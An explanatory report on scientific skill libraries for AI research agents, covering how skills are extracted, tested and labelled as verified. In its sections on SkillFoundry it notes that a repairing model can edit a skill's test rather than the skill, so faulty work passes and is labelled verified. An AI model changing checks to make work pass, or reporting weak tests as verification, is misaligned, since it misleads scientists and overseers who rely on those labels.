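# Verified skill libraries for AI research agents: what testing and provenance contribute to reliable analysis

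## What is an agent skill, and why do research agents need libraries of them?

A research agent is a language model, with software around it, that plans and runs scientific analyses by writing code and calling tools. A biologist can give one a table of gene counts and a question in plain English. The agent will then choose a statistical package, write a script, run it, fix it if it crashes, and return figures with a written summary. An agent skill is a directory of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts and reference documents, which the agent loads when it needs to do that kind of task. Companies and academic groups now publish libraries of skills for scientific work.

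The case for these libraries starts with the fact that code can run and still carry out an analysis that no specialist would accept. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a library of 163 skills that the company K-Dense maintains. It opens with mistakes that an agent might make on sequencing data and that need not produce an error message. The agent might compare groups without correcting for the number of tests, read the start of a genomic interval in the BED format as counted from one when the format counts from zero, or treat 100 cells from each of three mice as 300 independent replicates.

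In the mouse example, if the experimenter treated whole mice, then cells from one mouse resemble one another because they share its genes, cage and handling. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between mice. An average over 300 cells, 100 from each of three mice, is then only as precise as an average over 300 / (1 + 99ρ) independent cells. That is about 28 cells when ρ is 0.1, and it falls to three as ρ approaches 1. At ρ = 0.1, a test that treats the sample size as 300 will use standard errors more than three times too small and will tend to find effects that are not there. The K-Dense skill on experimental design includes an instruction for the agent to use "n = 3 (mice)".

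Agents' error rate on real work is harder to measure because real requests come without an answer key. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) took the first message and any attachments from each of 178 user sessions on K-Dense's commercial platform and ran them under nine models in identical sandboxes. Three language models opened the output files, without being told which system had produced them, and scored each run from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions. A score of 8 meant that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. Scientific accuracy averaged 6.22 and communication averaged 7.33. Accuracy scored lower than communication for all nine models, by 0.21 to 2.26 points. The judges flagged overclaiming most often, in 31.4% of assessments. They flagged statistical malpractice in 8.4% of assessments in the life sciences, compared with 1.1% in chemistry and materials.

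The direction of that gap is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because the strictest judge called 22.2% of runs fully successful, the most lenient called 48.9%, and there was no human baseline. K-Dense also has a commercial interest in the gap. The models ran without any skills installed, so K-Bench provides evidence of a need but not evidence that skills meet it.

In 2024, the ScienceAgentBench team analysed the errors agents made on its benchmark of data-driven discovery tasks. According to Kassis and colleagues' summary, most failures were programs that ran but did the wrong thing, often because they misused discipline-specific tools. Those agents are now out of date, but K-Dense's diagnosis for 2026 is similar. It says agents lack procedural knowledge, such as which test a field accepts, which database's identifiers are authoritative and which caveats must accompany a result.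 That knowledge is scattered across package manuals, reporting guidelines and the habits of laboratories. An agent can try to reconstruct it for every task, but *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) points out that the bioinformatics code a general-purpose model writes varies from session to session and may contain subtle errors. A library lets someone write the procedure down once, where other people can read and correct it.

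### What a skill contains

The AI company Anthropic introduced the now common format in October 2025 and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, published it as an open standard that December. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which contains a short header of labelled fields followed by instructions in formatted text. The header must include a name and a description of what the skill does and when to use it. Four optional fields cover the licence, the software environment the skill needs, the tools it may use without asking, and free-form metadata. Three optional subdirectories hold scripts, reference documents and static assets such as templates.

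One K-Dense skill covers the validation of laboratory measurement methods. Its first two rules are to establish which regulatory framework governs the method before designing anything and to state the acceptance criteria before collecting data. The skill also includes Python scripts. Of the library's 163 skills, 105 have files in the scripts directory, 154 have reference documents, and three consist of the instruction file alone. The agent can run a skill's script if one exists for a given step; otherwise it has to write new code, and the output is only as reliable as that code.

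Definitions of a skill vary in strictness. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill formally as S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition that determines whether the skill applies to the present situation and goal. π is the policy, which maps what the agent has seen and done so far to its next action. T determines when the skill has finished, and R is an interface with a name, parameters and return values. A SKILL.md file fits this definition loosely. Its description serves as C, and its instructions and scripts serve as π, but the header has no place for T or for the parameters in R, so the author must put them in the text or leave them out. Corpas and colleagues define a skill more strictly, as a versioned unit with code, configuration, input and output specifications and a test suite. The 58 K-Dense skills without scripts, which also have no test suites,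 would not meet that definition.

### How an agent loads a skill

The host, such as Claude Code, Codex or Google Antigravity, is the software around the model that lists the installed skills, loads them and runs commands. The format loads skills in stages because a large library would not fit in the model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. At startup, the context window holds the host's own instructions, the name and description of each installed skill, and the user's message. If the user wants a form filled in, the model opens the PDF skill's SKILL.md, which mentions a second file with directions for forms. The model opens that file too, then starts the task. If the user only wants text extracted, the model doesn't open the directions for forms, so they take up no space in the context window.

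The table compares the sizes the *Specification* recommends with those Kassis and colleagues measured in the K-Dense library. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Stage | Loaded when | Recommended | Measured median | Whole library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | At startup, for every skill | About 100 | 67 per skill | 14,246 |
| Instruction file | The agent selects the skill | Under 5,000 | 2,857 per skill | 482,506 |
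| Reference documents | The task calls for one | No figure | 2,000 per file | 2,480,674 |

Keeping all 163 skills available thus takes up 7.1% of a 200,000-token window. Real tasks use several skills at once. The median example among the 46 worked examples in the K-Dense documentation names ten skills. Their instruction files, together with the descriptions of all 163 skills, take up 47,706 tokens, or 23.9% of the window. If the agent also opened every reference document for the skills each example names, 29 of the 46 examples would exceed the window. Larger windows help, but even the 1,048,576-token windows of two models in K-Bench could not hold the library's full documentation, which is nearly three times that size.

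These counts cover text in files but exclude scripts, tool output and whatever the host adds, so a working session holds more. They also don't measure whether an agent picks the right skill. Staging makes that choice harder in one respect, because the agent must choose based on a description of about 67 tokens, before it has seen anything else in the directory.

### Tools, retrieved passages and workflow engines

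Suppose an agent has to find genes whose activity differs between treated and untreated tissue, but the laboratory processed all the treated samples on one day and all the untreated samples on another. No analysis of these data can separate the effect of the treatment from the effect of the processing day.

A tool, in the usual sense, is a single call with a fixed interface. A differential expression tool would run its test on whatever table the agent passed to it and return a list of genes. Retrieval software searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question. It might return a paragraph from the statistical package's manual, probably about the function's arguments, but not necessarily the steps that come before and after. A workflow engine such as Nextflow executes a graph of steps that a developer has fixed in advance. It would process the samples the same way on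 every run, and it would finish normally on this confounded experiment too, unless the developer had included a check for confounding.

The K-Dense skill for this kind of data warns that with this design "the effect is unrecoverable". An agent that follows the skill should stop and report the problem, but a model may skip or misapply the skill's text, whereas Nextflow executes its graph as written. In practice the two work together. As Corpas and colleagues note, a skill can wrap a Nextflow module, so that the engine handles the execution and the skill explains why to choose that module, which parameters to set and which failures to look for.

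### Where skills come from

People write some skills by hand, though they may start from a language model's draft. The K-Dense team usually does this, then reviews the text and tries out the workflow if the necessary software is available. The library's records credit 131 skills to the company and 24 to outside contributors. Another four are copied from Anthropic's public collection, and four have no named author.

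Agents can also learn skills from their own successes. Voyager (2023), which played the video game Minecraft, was an early example of an agent with a library of executable skills. Jiang and colleagues write that a curriculum proposed harder and harder tasks, and the agent's solution to each new task it completed became a candidate for the library. This suits a game, where the agent can see whether it has crafted the pickaxe, but an analysis of gene expression gives no comparable signal of success.

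Extracted skills come from an automated pipeline that reads documentation, code repositories, notebooks or papers and turns the procedures it finds into skill directories. These sources are the work of specialists, which is an advantage over trial and error, and the pipeline can cover far more material than a team writing skills by hand. But an agent may well use a skill that no person has read, so automated checks and labels matter more in these libraries than in a handwritten one.

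### What a library can attach to a skill

Four kinds of information matter here. A verification status records which checks a skill has passed, with values such as untested, repaired or verified. A domain tag places the skill in a field, for example genomics or cheminformatics. Tests are the checks themselves, in a form that others can rerun. Source provenance is the record of which documents, code and authors the skill came from. (Run provenance is a different record, of the skill versions, data, software and model behind one particular result.)

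The standard header has no dedicated field for any of the four, so each library handles them in its own way. The K-Dense skill for method validation lists its version number, author and last review date in the free-form metadata. The library's tests are in a separate part of the repository that the agent does not receive. The paper groups the library's skills into 16 subject categories, but the skills themselves have no category tag.

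Corpas and colleagues describe a failure in ClawBio, a community library of genomics skills. A computational biologist gave one skill an input file with no genetic data, and it returned "all-normal" results with recommended doses for 51 drugs. The skill now halts with an error on empty and malformed files. An easy-to-write test with an empty file would have caught the fault before release. That test would not have shown that the dosing rules were medically right, or that an agent works better with the skill than without it. Showing that the skill improves an agent's work takes a controlled comparison, and K-Dense acknowledges that it reports none for its library. A label such as "verified" could therefore mean that a skill runs, that it helps, or that it teaches the right procedure, which are separate claims.

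### How widely scientists use skills

Nobody has published a count of scientific analyses that used a skill, and the closest available evidence is download data. The K-Dense repository had 37,905 stars on GitHub on 29 August 2026, and 15,682 distinct clients had copied it in the preceding 14 days. Kassis and colleagues estimate the total number of clients, including those not seen in that period, by assuming that each copies the repository on any given day with the same probability p. The chance of seeing a client at least once in 14 days is then q = 1 − (1 − p)^14, and the clients that appear copy it on 14p/q days on average. The observed average was 1.29 days, which gives p ≈ 0.041, q ≈ 0.44 and a total of roughly 36,000 clients. This is probably an underestimate because clients differ in their habits. However, many will be automated build servers, and copying a library does not mean using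 it in research.

Google has been adding scientific skills to Antigravity. *Gemini for Science* (Kohli and Matias) announced a first set covering more than 30 life-science databases and tools. In November 2026, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presented skills for drug discovery, and *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) followed with skills for interpreting mass spectra. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, 2026) reported the release of two literature skills, Dataset Curator and Citation Checker, on 1 December. Dataset Curator extracts measurements from papers and their supplementary spreadsheets and keeps each number traceable to its source. Google says it can cut weeks of extraction to hours, according to *Google Antigravity Adds Citation Checks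 and Data Extraction* (Abdullahi, 2026). Citation Checker checks whether a cited paper supports the claim that cites it.

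## How are skills extracted from documentation, code and papers?

An extraction pipeline has to find suitable sources, turn them into a procedure an agent can follow, and decide whether to keep the result. Research groups have published several pipelines since 2025, which differ most in how much code they run. Some keep only what passes a test, while the largest produces written guidance without running any code.

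### How SkillFoundry builds a skill

*SKILLFOUNDRY* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from Carnegie Mellon University that builds whole skill directories, with scripts and tests where it can produce them. Language models carry out the stages, each of which has its own prompt.

The pipeline starts from a tree of scientific domains. Its inner nodes are fields and subfields, and each leaf is a task that a skill could cover. The researchers wrote the first version of the tree by hand, centring it on computational biology and including neighbouring areas such as chemistry and visualization. Each node stores its sources, its skills, their recent test results and a rough coverage flag. The pipeline uses this information to pick a branch where a new skill would add the most. Good candidates include leaves with useful sources but no working skill, and leaves whose skills keep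 failing their tests.

Next, a model searches for sources on that branch, prioritizing official documentation, maintained repositories, package references, workflows, notebooks and methods papers over general web text. Shen and colleagues consider this the stage that needs the most reasoning, and they run GPT-5.4 at high effort only here. The same model writes the skills at medium effort, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini tests and repairs them and checks them for novelty.

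The model extracts an operational contract from the sources. The contract is a structured description of the task's scope, inputs, outputs, required software and steps, with links to the sources and, where possible, a command that tests the result. The model then compiles the contract into a package with instructions for the agent, machine-readable metadata, a record of sources, and any scripts, example files and tests.

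The package must run as its contract specifies and handle small artificial inputs correctly. A skill meant for a computing cluster is also tested for that use. If a skill fails, a model diagnoses the problem, edits the code or the test, and tries again until the skill passes or the pipeline drops it. Because the model may edit the test, a pass after repair is weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt. A shared registry records whether each skill is untested, repaired or verified, and the prompt includes the instruction to "keep verification labels honest".

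A skill that passes still has to add something to the library. The pipeline compares it with the library's own skills and with public collections, then accepts it as a new leaf, merges it with an existing skill, marks it for review or sets it aside as redundant. The pipeline records the outcome in the tree and uses it when choosing the next branch. Broad branches can split when the search finds stable subareas, and weak ones can merge or disappear.

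Several workers can build skills for different leaves at once. Each works in its own copy of the repository, and the pipeline automatically merges only the files that belong to that worker's leaf. A later stage updates the shared registry, because parallel edits could leave it inconsistent. A user can also skip the choice of branch and request a skill for one particular task, and the pipeline then uses the same contract format and tests.

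### An example of a contract

The contract below is an invented example with the fields Shen and colleagues list. The task is to find genes whose activity differs between two conditions, using DESeq2, a common R package for this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Compare gene activity between two conditions in bulk RNA sequencing data with biological replicates. Not for single-cell data. |
| Inputs | `counts.csv`: unnormalised whole-number counts, one row per gene and one column per sample. `samples.csv`: the condition and batch of each sample. The name of the baseline condition. |
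| Outputs | `results.csv`: log2 fold change, standard error, p-value and adjusted p-value for each gene. `session.txt`: software versions. |
| Dependencies | R and DESeq2 at fixed versions; no network access |
| Steps | 1. Check that both files list the same samples in the same order. 2. Stop if any count is negative or fractional. 3. Stop if condition and batch coincide. 4. Fit a model with condition and, if there is more than one, batch. 5. Compare the other condition with the baseline and adjust for the number of genes. 6. Write the output files. |
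| Source links | The DESeq2 user guide and reference manual; the 2014 paper that introduced the method |
| Test command | `Rscript scripts/run_de.R --counts tests/counts.csv --samples tests/samples.csv --baseline control --out tests/out` |

Parts of this contract spell out steps a specialist would take without thinking. For example, R by default treats the alphabetically first condition as the baseline. In a study that compares "drug" with "placebo", a gene that the drug switches on would therefore get a negative fold change, and the script would finish without an error. The contract prevents this by making the baseline a required input.

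Step 3 is there for a similar reason. When condition and batch coincide, DESeq2 will not fit a model that includes both, but it will fit one that omits batch and return a list of genes without a warning. A tutorial whose samples all came from one batch need not mention this problem, so a skill extracted from that tutorial alone would probably lack the check.

The toy data determine how much the test command can check. If nobody knows which genes should differ, the test only confirms that the script runs and writes a table, and a script with the baseline reversed would still pass. If the toy data contain 20 genes with doubled activity, the test can also check that those 20 come out positive.

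### SkillFoundry's yield and novelty

By April 2026, SkillFoundry had produced 286 skills from 394 sources. The skills cover 27 domains and 254 subdomains, an average of only slightly more than one per subdomain. Writing the skills took the most running time, followed by searching for sources, while testing took relatively little. Shen and colleagues capped the search and did not report what the models cost to run.

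They also report that 71.1% of the extracted skills were novel. The pipeline searched existing collections, such as the marketplaces SkillHub and SkillsMP, using keywords derived from each skill's task description. It counted a skill as novel if it found no existing skill that completes the same task. Otherwise, it discarded the new skill if an existing one had the same task and method, and merged the two if they complemented each other. The percentage probably refers to all the candidates, including the discarded ones, because no whole number of skills out of 286 rounds to 71.1%.

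The true share is probably lower. The pipeline counts a failed search as novelty, so it would miss an existing skill that describes the same task in different words. The comparison also covers only other skills, so a skill for a popular package could count as novel because no marketplace has it, even if a model learned everything in it during training. Novelty is also no evidence that a procedure is correct. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they have validated most of the skills only inside the pipeline, and they advise caution where reliability matters.

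### Paper2Agent: functions from a paper's tutorials

Paper2Agent, which Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025) present in *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents*, turns a single paper and its code into a server rather than a skill directory. The server follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. It offers functions that an agent can call, reference material such as the paper's text and datasets, and prompts that set out the order of steps in a workflow. Together these do much of what a skill does, but the functions contain fixed code, so the agent doesn't have to write its own.

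An orchestrating agent coordinates four sub-agents:

- The environment manager installs the paper's software in a clean workspace and makes sure that it runs.
- The tutorial scanner searches the repository for genuine tutorials and sets other files aside.
- The tool extractor turns the reusable steps of a tutorial into functions. If the tutorial's author typed a file name or a threshold into the code, it becomes a parameter that the user can set.
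- The tester writes checks based on the tutorial's own examples, compares the resulting numbers and figures with the originals, and repairs what fails. If a function keeps failing, the tester removes the marker that would make it visible to agents, and the finished server does not include it.

Before extraction, Paper2Agent also runs the selected tutorials from start to finish to record their inputs, outputs and unstated assumptions.

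The main evaluation used AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene regulation. Paper2Agent produced 22 functions from AlphaGenome's code in about three hours on a laptop, without human help. Miao and colleagues then wrote 15 questions based on the AlphaGenome tutorial and 15 new ones. The agent with the extracted functions answered all 30 correctly. Claude Code, working directly from a copy of the repository, got 9 of the tutorial questions and 12 of the new ones right. Biomni, a general-purpose biomedical agent, got 6 and 9 right. The agent with the extracted functions also had median run times 1.8 to 4.6 times shorter than those of the other two.

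The answer to a typical question was one number, such as a variant's score in motor neurons, and the researchers established the right answers by running the original code. The comparison tests whether an agent can operate AlphaGenome, which is what the functions are for. It is also small, so a perfect score on 30 questions is compatible with a true success rate as low as 88% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval), and the three-question lead over Claude Code on the new questions could easily be chance. All three agents used Claude Sonnet 4, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably make fewer mistakes with the repository alone.

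Miao and colleagues also used Paper2Agent to convert part of Scanpy, a widely used package for single-cell data, into seven functions in about 45 minutes. They ran these on three public datasets that were not in Scanpy's repository, and the results matched those of human analysts. But the analysts followed the official Scanpy tutorials, and the functions also came from Scanpy's tutorial material. The agreement therefore shows that Paper2Agent copied the procedure faithfully, but not that the tutorial's settings were right for those datasets.

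Functions help less when their results need interpreting. The researchers asked the AlphaGenome agent why a variant on chromosome 1 is associated with LDL cholesterol. The AlphaGenome paper had emphasised two genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1, but the agent chose a third, SORT1. AlphaGenome gave SORT1 a high score of 0.99982, slightly below the 0.99998 it gave each of the other two. The agent also cited the role of SORT1's protein in LDL secretion, which is background biology rather than an AlphaGenome result. The researchers then checked data from human liver tissue and found that the variant is associated with the activity of all three genes. They present the agent's disagreement with the paper as a strength, because readers can use such an agent to re-examine published conclusions. However, the choice of gene remained open even though every function may have worked as intended.

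Paper2Agent needs a working codebase and cannot produce reliable functions from code that is incomplete, poorly documented or full of unresolved errors. Miao and colleagues suggest that how easily a paper can be converted could serve as a practical measure of its reproducibility.

### Code2MCP: how often conversion fails

In *Code2MCP*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tried to convert 50 repositories, five from each of ten fields. A sample this size gives some indication of how often conversion fails, which a few case studies can't. Their pipeline rebuilds a repository's software environment, identifies useful functionality, and writes functions and tests for it. When a test fails, one agent diagnoses the error and another rewrites the affected files, up to a fixed number of attempts.

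A conversion counted as successful if the pipeline rebuilt the environment from the repository's own specifications, the server started and passed a standard validation, and at least three documented functions, selected in advance, worked when called automatically.

The pipeline rebuilt 38 of the 50 environments. It passed the basic tests for 24 repositories without repairs, and the repair loop fixed 8 of the 19 repositories listed as initially failing. In total, 32 conversions succeeded, or 64%. The success rate was 80% each in mathematics, astronomy and linguistics and 40% in physics, though each field had only five repositories.

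Ouyang and colleagues attached 42 failure labels to the 18 failed repositories, since one repository can fail in several ways. More than half the labels concerned the environment or wrong guesses about how to call the code. They also recorded a main type of failure for all but one repository:

| Main failure | Repositories | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environment or dependencies impossible to rebuild | 5 | scikit-bio, Prophet |
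| Wrong inference about how to call the code | 4 | SciPy, Biopython |
| Scripts or interactive programs that don't reduce to functions | 3 | PsychoPy |
| Bug or version conflict inside the repository | 3 | SunPy, pyproj |
| Wrong import paths | 1 | gensim |
| Output that breaks the MCP format | 1 | MetPy |
| None recorded | 1 | PyDy |

SciPy and Biopython are among the most widely used scientific packages in Python, so popularity and good documentation evidently don't guarantee a conversion. However, the pipeline ran on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a current model would probably convert more of these repositories. On a smaller set, ten graduate students who wrote the same kind of server by hand had success rates similar to Code2MCP's in most fields, but they needed hours, while Code2MCP took tens of minutes.

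A repository could count as a success even if some of its functions failed their tests. The astronomy package Astropy, for example, counted as one with five of its eight functions passing. The results for the 32 converted repositories add up to 302 functions, of which 271 passed.

Functions that pass their tests can also contain decisions that a user wouldn't expect. Ouyang and colleagues print the code of several, including one that calculates a protein's properties from its sequence. It first deletes every letter that doesn't stand for one of the 20 standard amino acids. If a protein contains selenocysteine, written as U, the function would return the molecular weight of a shorter protein and report success. The output includes the shortened sequence but doesn't flag the change. Another function calculates the Z-transform, an infinite sum used in signal processing. If the exact calculation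 raises an error, it adds up the first 101 terms instead and again reports success. Tests on ordinary inputs would miss both problems.

### SkillCenter: written guidance at scale

*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave up execution to reach a larger scale. Its pipeline distilled 114,565 skills from 55,199 sources collected between January and March 2026. The full library has 216,938 skills, but the other 102,373 are existing skills that the team gathered from GitHub and the ClawHub marketplace and did not put through the pipeline.

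Journal papers were the pipeline's largest source, supplying 86,594 skills from 29,114 papers, or about three per paper. Another 20,071 skills came from the same number of GitHub repositories, and the rest came from preprints, web pages and answers on the programming forum Stack Overflow.

The pipeline first cuts each source to 12,000 characters. A language model, GPT-5.2, then reads an excerpt of up to 4,000 characters and judges whether the source can yield usable instructions, letting borderline sources through. The model writes a skill from a template, which for technical sources has sections for background, use cases, inputs, outputs, up to 12 steps, verification and quoted evidence. Up to three rounds of revision fill in missing sections and apply the model's own suggestions. A final filter rejects skills with a low quality score, an unsuitable licence, too much copied text or too many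 "not provided" entries. None of these stages runs a skill's code or commands, or carries out the checks its verification section lists for the agent.

A journal paper can yield separate skills on its central idea, experimental design, methods and figures, so many of the skills don't describe how to carry out an analysis. Methods account for 22% of the journal skills, while ideas and figures together account for 52%. One experimental design skill, from a *PLOS Biology* paper on fruit flies, is a set of instructions for testing whether the effect of diet depends on the combination of mitochondrial and nuclear genes. An execution test could not check its advice to use replicate cages, a matched nuclear background and randomised cage positions, although that advice is statistically sound.

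The format also loses detail. Twelve thousand characters is about 2,000 words, much shorter than most research articles. The pipeline can pick out sections of journal papers, but settings that appear late in a long methods section may never reach the model. Undocumented code is another weak point. In an example from Sha and colleagues, a repository had a program but no README file, and the resulting skill had a vague background section, inputs marked "not provided" and steps that only restated lines of code. Templates can also produce skills with little content specific to the source. A paper on diabetes medication and a paper on nesting turtles led to nearly identical skills for extracting figures and data links.

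### What each route captures and loses

| Pipeline | Reads | Captures | Tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFoundry | Documentation, repositories, notebooks and papers on one task | A whole procedure with stated inputs, outputs and dependencies | Alternatives to the chosen method; depth within a subfield |
| Paper2Agent | One paper, its code and its tutorials | The behaviour of the original code and the order of the tutorial's steps | Problems that the tutorial's data don't have |
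| Code2MCP | One repository | How to install and call the software | When to use a function and how to interpret its output |
| SkillCenter | Papers, README files, web pages and forum answers | Study design, reasons and practical advice | Runnable code; details beyond the length limit |

The differences matter for a confounded experiment, such as the earlier one with treated and untreated tissue. Code2MCP would turn a differential expression package into an ordinary tool, and the agent would have to notice the confounding itself. Paper2Agent would produce a function that reproduces the tutorial's results, but if the tutorial's data are not confounded, its tests would not reveal that a check for confounding is missing. SkillCenter could extract a warning from a methods paper or a forum answer, but the agent would then have to write the check. A SkillFoundry contract can include both the warning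 and a script that enforces it, if the search finds a source that mentions the problem.

All four depend on someone having written the knowledge down in public. Papers mostly report the analysis that worked, and tutorials use data that suit the method. Both leave out much of what a specialist knows about settings that fail or results that look too good. *SkillFab* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people could contribute such knowledge directly. Anyone who notices that agents lack a skill can file a request before any code exists. A developer, who may be a person or an agent, then builds the package, and a maintainer inspects the exact files before publication. One example turns established practice for running software in Docker containers, including cleanup, into a skill. This process is slower than automatic extraction. Because the maintainer can also be an agent,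 review doesn't guarantee that a specialist has read the skill.

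## What has been checked when a skill is marked as verified?

Libraries use words such as "verified" and "validated" for very different amounts of checking. At one extreme, a program has only confirmed that the instruction file starts with a name and a description. At the other, several hospitals have run the skill on their own patients' samples and got matching results. The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly from weakest to strongest.

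| Check | What a pass establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The host can list and load the skill | Everything about its content |
| Code that parses | The scripts have no syntax errors | Whether they run |
| Execution test | The skill runs with its stated inputs and dependencies | Whether the output is correct |
| Synthetic-data test | The output has the expected form or values on small artificial inputs | Real data, which are larger and messier |
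| Test on real infrastructure | The skill runs on the cluster or service it needs | Whether the output is correct |
| Agent with and without the skill | The agent does better with the skill on the tasks in the comparison | Other tasks and other models |
| Public reference data | The output agrees with accepted answers | Data unlike the reference set |
| Expert review | A specialist considers the procedure sound | Faults that appear only when the code runs |
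| Multi-site validation | Independent groups get matching results on their own data | Populations and equipment that no site had |

Whether a check can detect a fault depends on the kind of fault. Suppose a skill for comparing gene activity reports every gene with a p-value below 0.05 and does not correct for the number of genes tested. Its header is valid, and its script parses and runs. A synthetic-data test might use 1,000 genes, 20 of which differ between the two groups. The script should find most of those 20, but it will also report about 49 of the other 980, because 5% of unchanged genes have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The skill will pass if the test only looks for the 20 real differences, but fail if the test also counts false positives. Running the script on a computing cluster would not help reveal the fault, but a statistician could find it by reading the instructions.

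The order in the table is therefore only approximate, and a skill can pass a strong check but fail a weak one. For example, the statistician might approve a skill whose script stops immediately because of a mistyped file name. The checks also test different things. Format checks and execution tests show whether a skill runs. Comparing an agent with and without the skill shows whether it helps. Reference data, expert review and trials at several sites provide evidence on whether the procedure is right, as can synthetic data in which the test's author has planted a known answer.

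### The tests behind SkillFoundry's labels

A SkillFoundry label mainly records whether a skill ran. Shen and colleagues write that the test behind a label may be only a smoke test, a short run that shows whether the skill works at all. A user who sees only "verified" can't tell whether the skill passed a demanding test or only ran without an error.

The synthetic-data test also checks that the skill accepts all the arguments and files its contract lists, and that it returns consistent output when given the same inputs under fixed conditions. This can expose missing inputs, broken interfaces and hidden dependence on a particular machine. But the skill with uncorrected p-values could pass, since it would return the same false positives every time. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't try to approximate the full scientific task.

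Tests often use synthetic data in place of live resources that are unavailable, unstable or too expensive to use repeatedly. If a skill queries an online database, for example, the test may supply a simulated reply. Passing shows that the skill can read the reply its author expected, but the real database may return a different format. For skills that run on computing clusters, a system test covers steps such as submitting a job through SLURM, a common scheduling program. This is stronger evidence that the skill will run where people need it, but it does little to show whether the results are correct.

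The pipeline also has a stage that compares an agent's work with and without the skill. GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller of the pipeline's two models, builds cases for the skill's task and checks whether the skill has a meaningful advantage over an improvised solution. If the advantage is weak or inconsistent, the model revises the skill and repeats the comparison. This would be the most informative of SkillFoundry's internal checks, but Shen and colleagues don't report how many skills went through it, how many cases each comparison used or how large the advantages were. Their list of the tests that every skill in the library has passed includes only the execution, synthetic-data and system tests, so "verified" shouldn't be read as evidence that a skill helps an agent.

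The library's 100% pass rate doesn't show how often the pipeline writes a faulty skill, because the pipeline repairs or drops skills that fail. The share that passed on the first attempt would be more useful, but the paper doesn't report it. It also doesn't report how many skills carry each label.

Repeated attempts also weaken a test. Suppose a faulty skill has a 10% chance of passing. If the model revises it and each of five successive versions is still faulty, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, assuming the chances are independent. This is a pessimistic case, because real revisions often fix the fault. But the risk is still a reason to keep "repaired" separate from "verified", as SkillFoundry's registry does.

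Shen and colleagues chose the smaller model for efficiency. That seems reasonable for execution tests, where most failures produce an error message and the model has to read it and make a limited change. It is riskier for the comparison with and without the skill, where the model has to judge which of two analyses is better, because a small model may well miss the subtle errors that make scientific skills necessary.

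### When models write both the skill and its tests

A test compares a skill's output with an expected answer. If the model that wrote the skill also supplies that answer, a single misunderstanding can make both wrong.

The BED format for genomic intervals counts positions from zero and excludes the end position, so an interval that starts at 100 and ends at 200 contains 100 bases. If a model writes a script to measure interval length as though BED counted from one and included both ends, the script will return 101. If the model then writes a test with the same error, the test will check for 101 and the skill will pass.

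Using a different model as the tester helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the writer misreads a convention in 10% of skills. If the tester independently made the same mistake 10% of the time, only 1% of skills would be wrong and still pass. If the tester shared every misunderstanding, all of the faulty 10% would pass. SkillFoundry is probably between these two cases. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same text. Shen and colleagues don't measure how often the two models' errors coincide.

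A wrong test can also lead the model to break a correct skill. If the script correctly returns 100 but the expected value in the test is 101, the test fails, and the repairing model has to decide whether to change the script or the test. SkillFoundry's repair prompt includes an instruction to diagnose a failure before editing anything, which should help, but the diagnosis depends on the same understanding of the format.

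A test can avoid this problem by taking its expected answer from somewhere else. Paper2Agent does this when it compares its functions' results with the numbers in the original tutorial. A test can also check a property that must hold whatever the right answer is. If someone shuffles the labels "treated" and "untreated" in a suitable dataset, a sound analysis should usually find few or no differences. The skill with uncorrected p-values would still report about 5% of the genes as different, so this test could expose the fault even if the test's author had never thought about multiple testing.

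The same problem can affect comparisons of an agent with and without a skill. If a model writes the tasks and the marking scheme from the skill's own text, the agent with the skill has effectively seen the marking scheme. Kassis and colleagues recommend taking the answer keys from published conventions instead.

### What K-Dense's checks cover

K-Dense relies more on people than SkillFoundry does, but it also runs automated checks, which Kassis and colleagues describe in unusual detail. They examined version 2.65.0 of Scientific Agent Skills, released on 29 August 2026. For each rule, they recorded which skills it applies to and which skills the repository actually checks. The table shows a selection. A pull request is a proposed change to the repository, and a failed check can block it.

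| Property | Skills it applies to | Skills checked on relevant pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| The header has a valid format | 163 | 163 |
| The bundled Python files parse | 105 | 105 |
| A test suite exists | 105 | 105 |
| Files named in the instructions exist | 163 | 105 |
| The test suite passes | 105 | 20 |
| The procedure is scientifically right | 163 | 0 |

All 163 skills pass the format checks, which cover fields such as the name, description and version number. Only the 105 skills with scripts undergo the ten structural checks, although the repository's documentation describes these as covering every skill. One structural check parses all 527 bundled Python files without running them. When Kassis and colleagues ran the structural checks on the whole library, they found broken file paths in two skills that had only documentation.

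Each of the 105 skills with scripts has a test suite, but K-Dense checks only that the suite exists. A suite can pass this check without testing much, and nobody has measured how much of each skill's code the suites run.

Only 20 of the suites, covering 12% of the library's skills, run automatically on relevant pull requests. K-Dense chose them because their scripts need no scientific packages. Running the full set would require a separate software environment for each skill, and some skills need graphics-card software or a local copy of MATLAB, which the hosted test machines don't have. As a result, the automated tests are weakest for the skills that depend most on scientific software. Under the contributor guide, maintainers should run the other 85 suites before a release, but the repository has no record of whether they did so for this one.

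A passing result can be misleading if the test runner loads the wrong file. Forty of the skills include a script called `_common.py`. If the test runner loaded two of these skills into the same Python process, it could use the first skill's file while testing the second, without raising an error. K-Dense avoids this by starting a new process for each skill.

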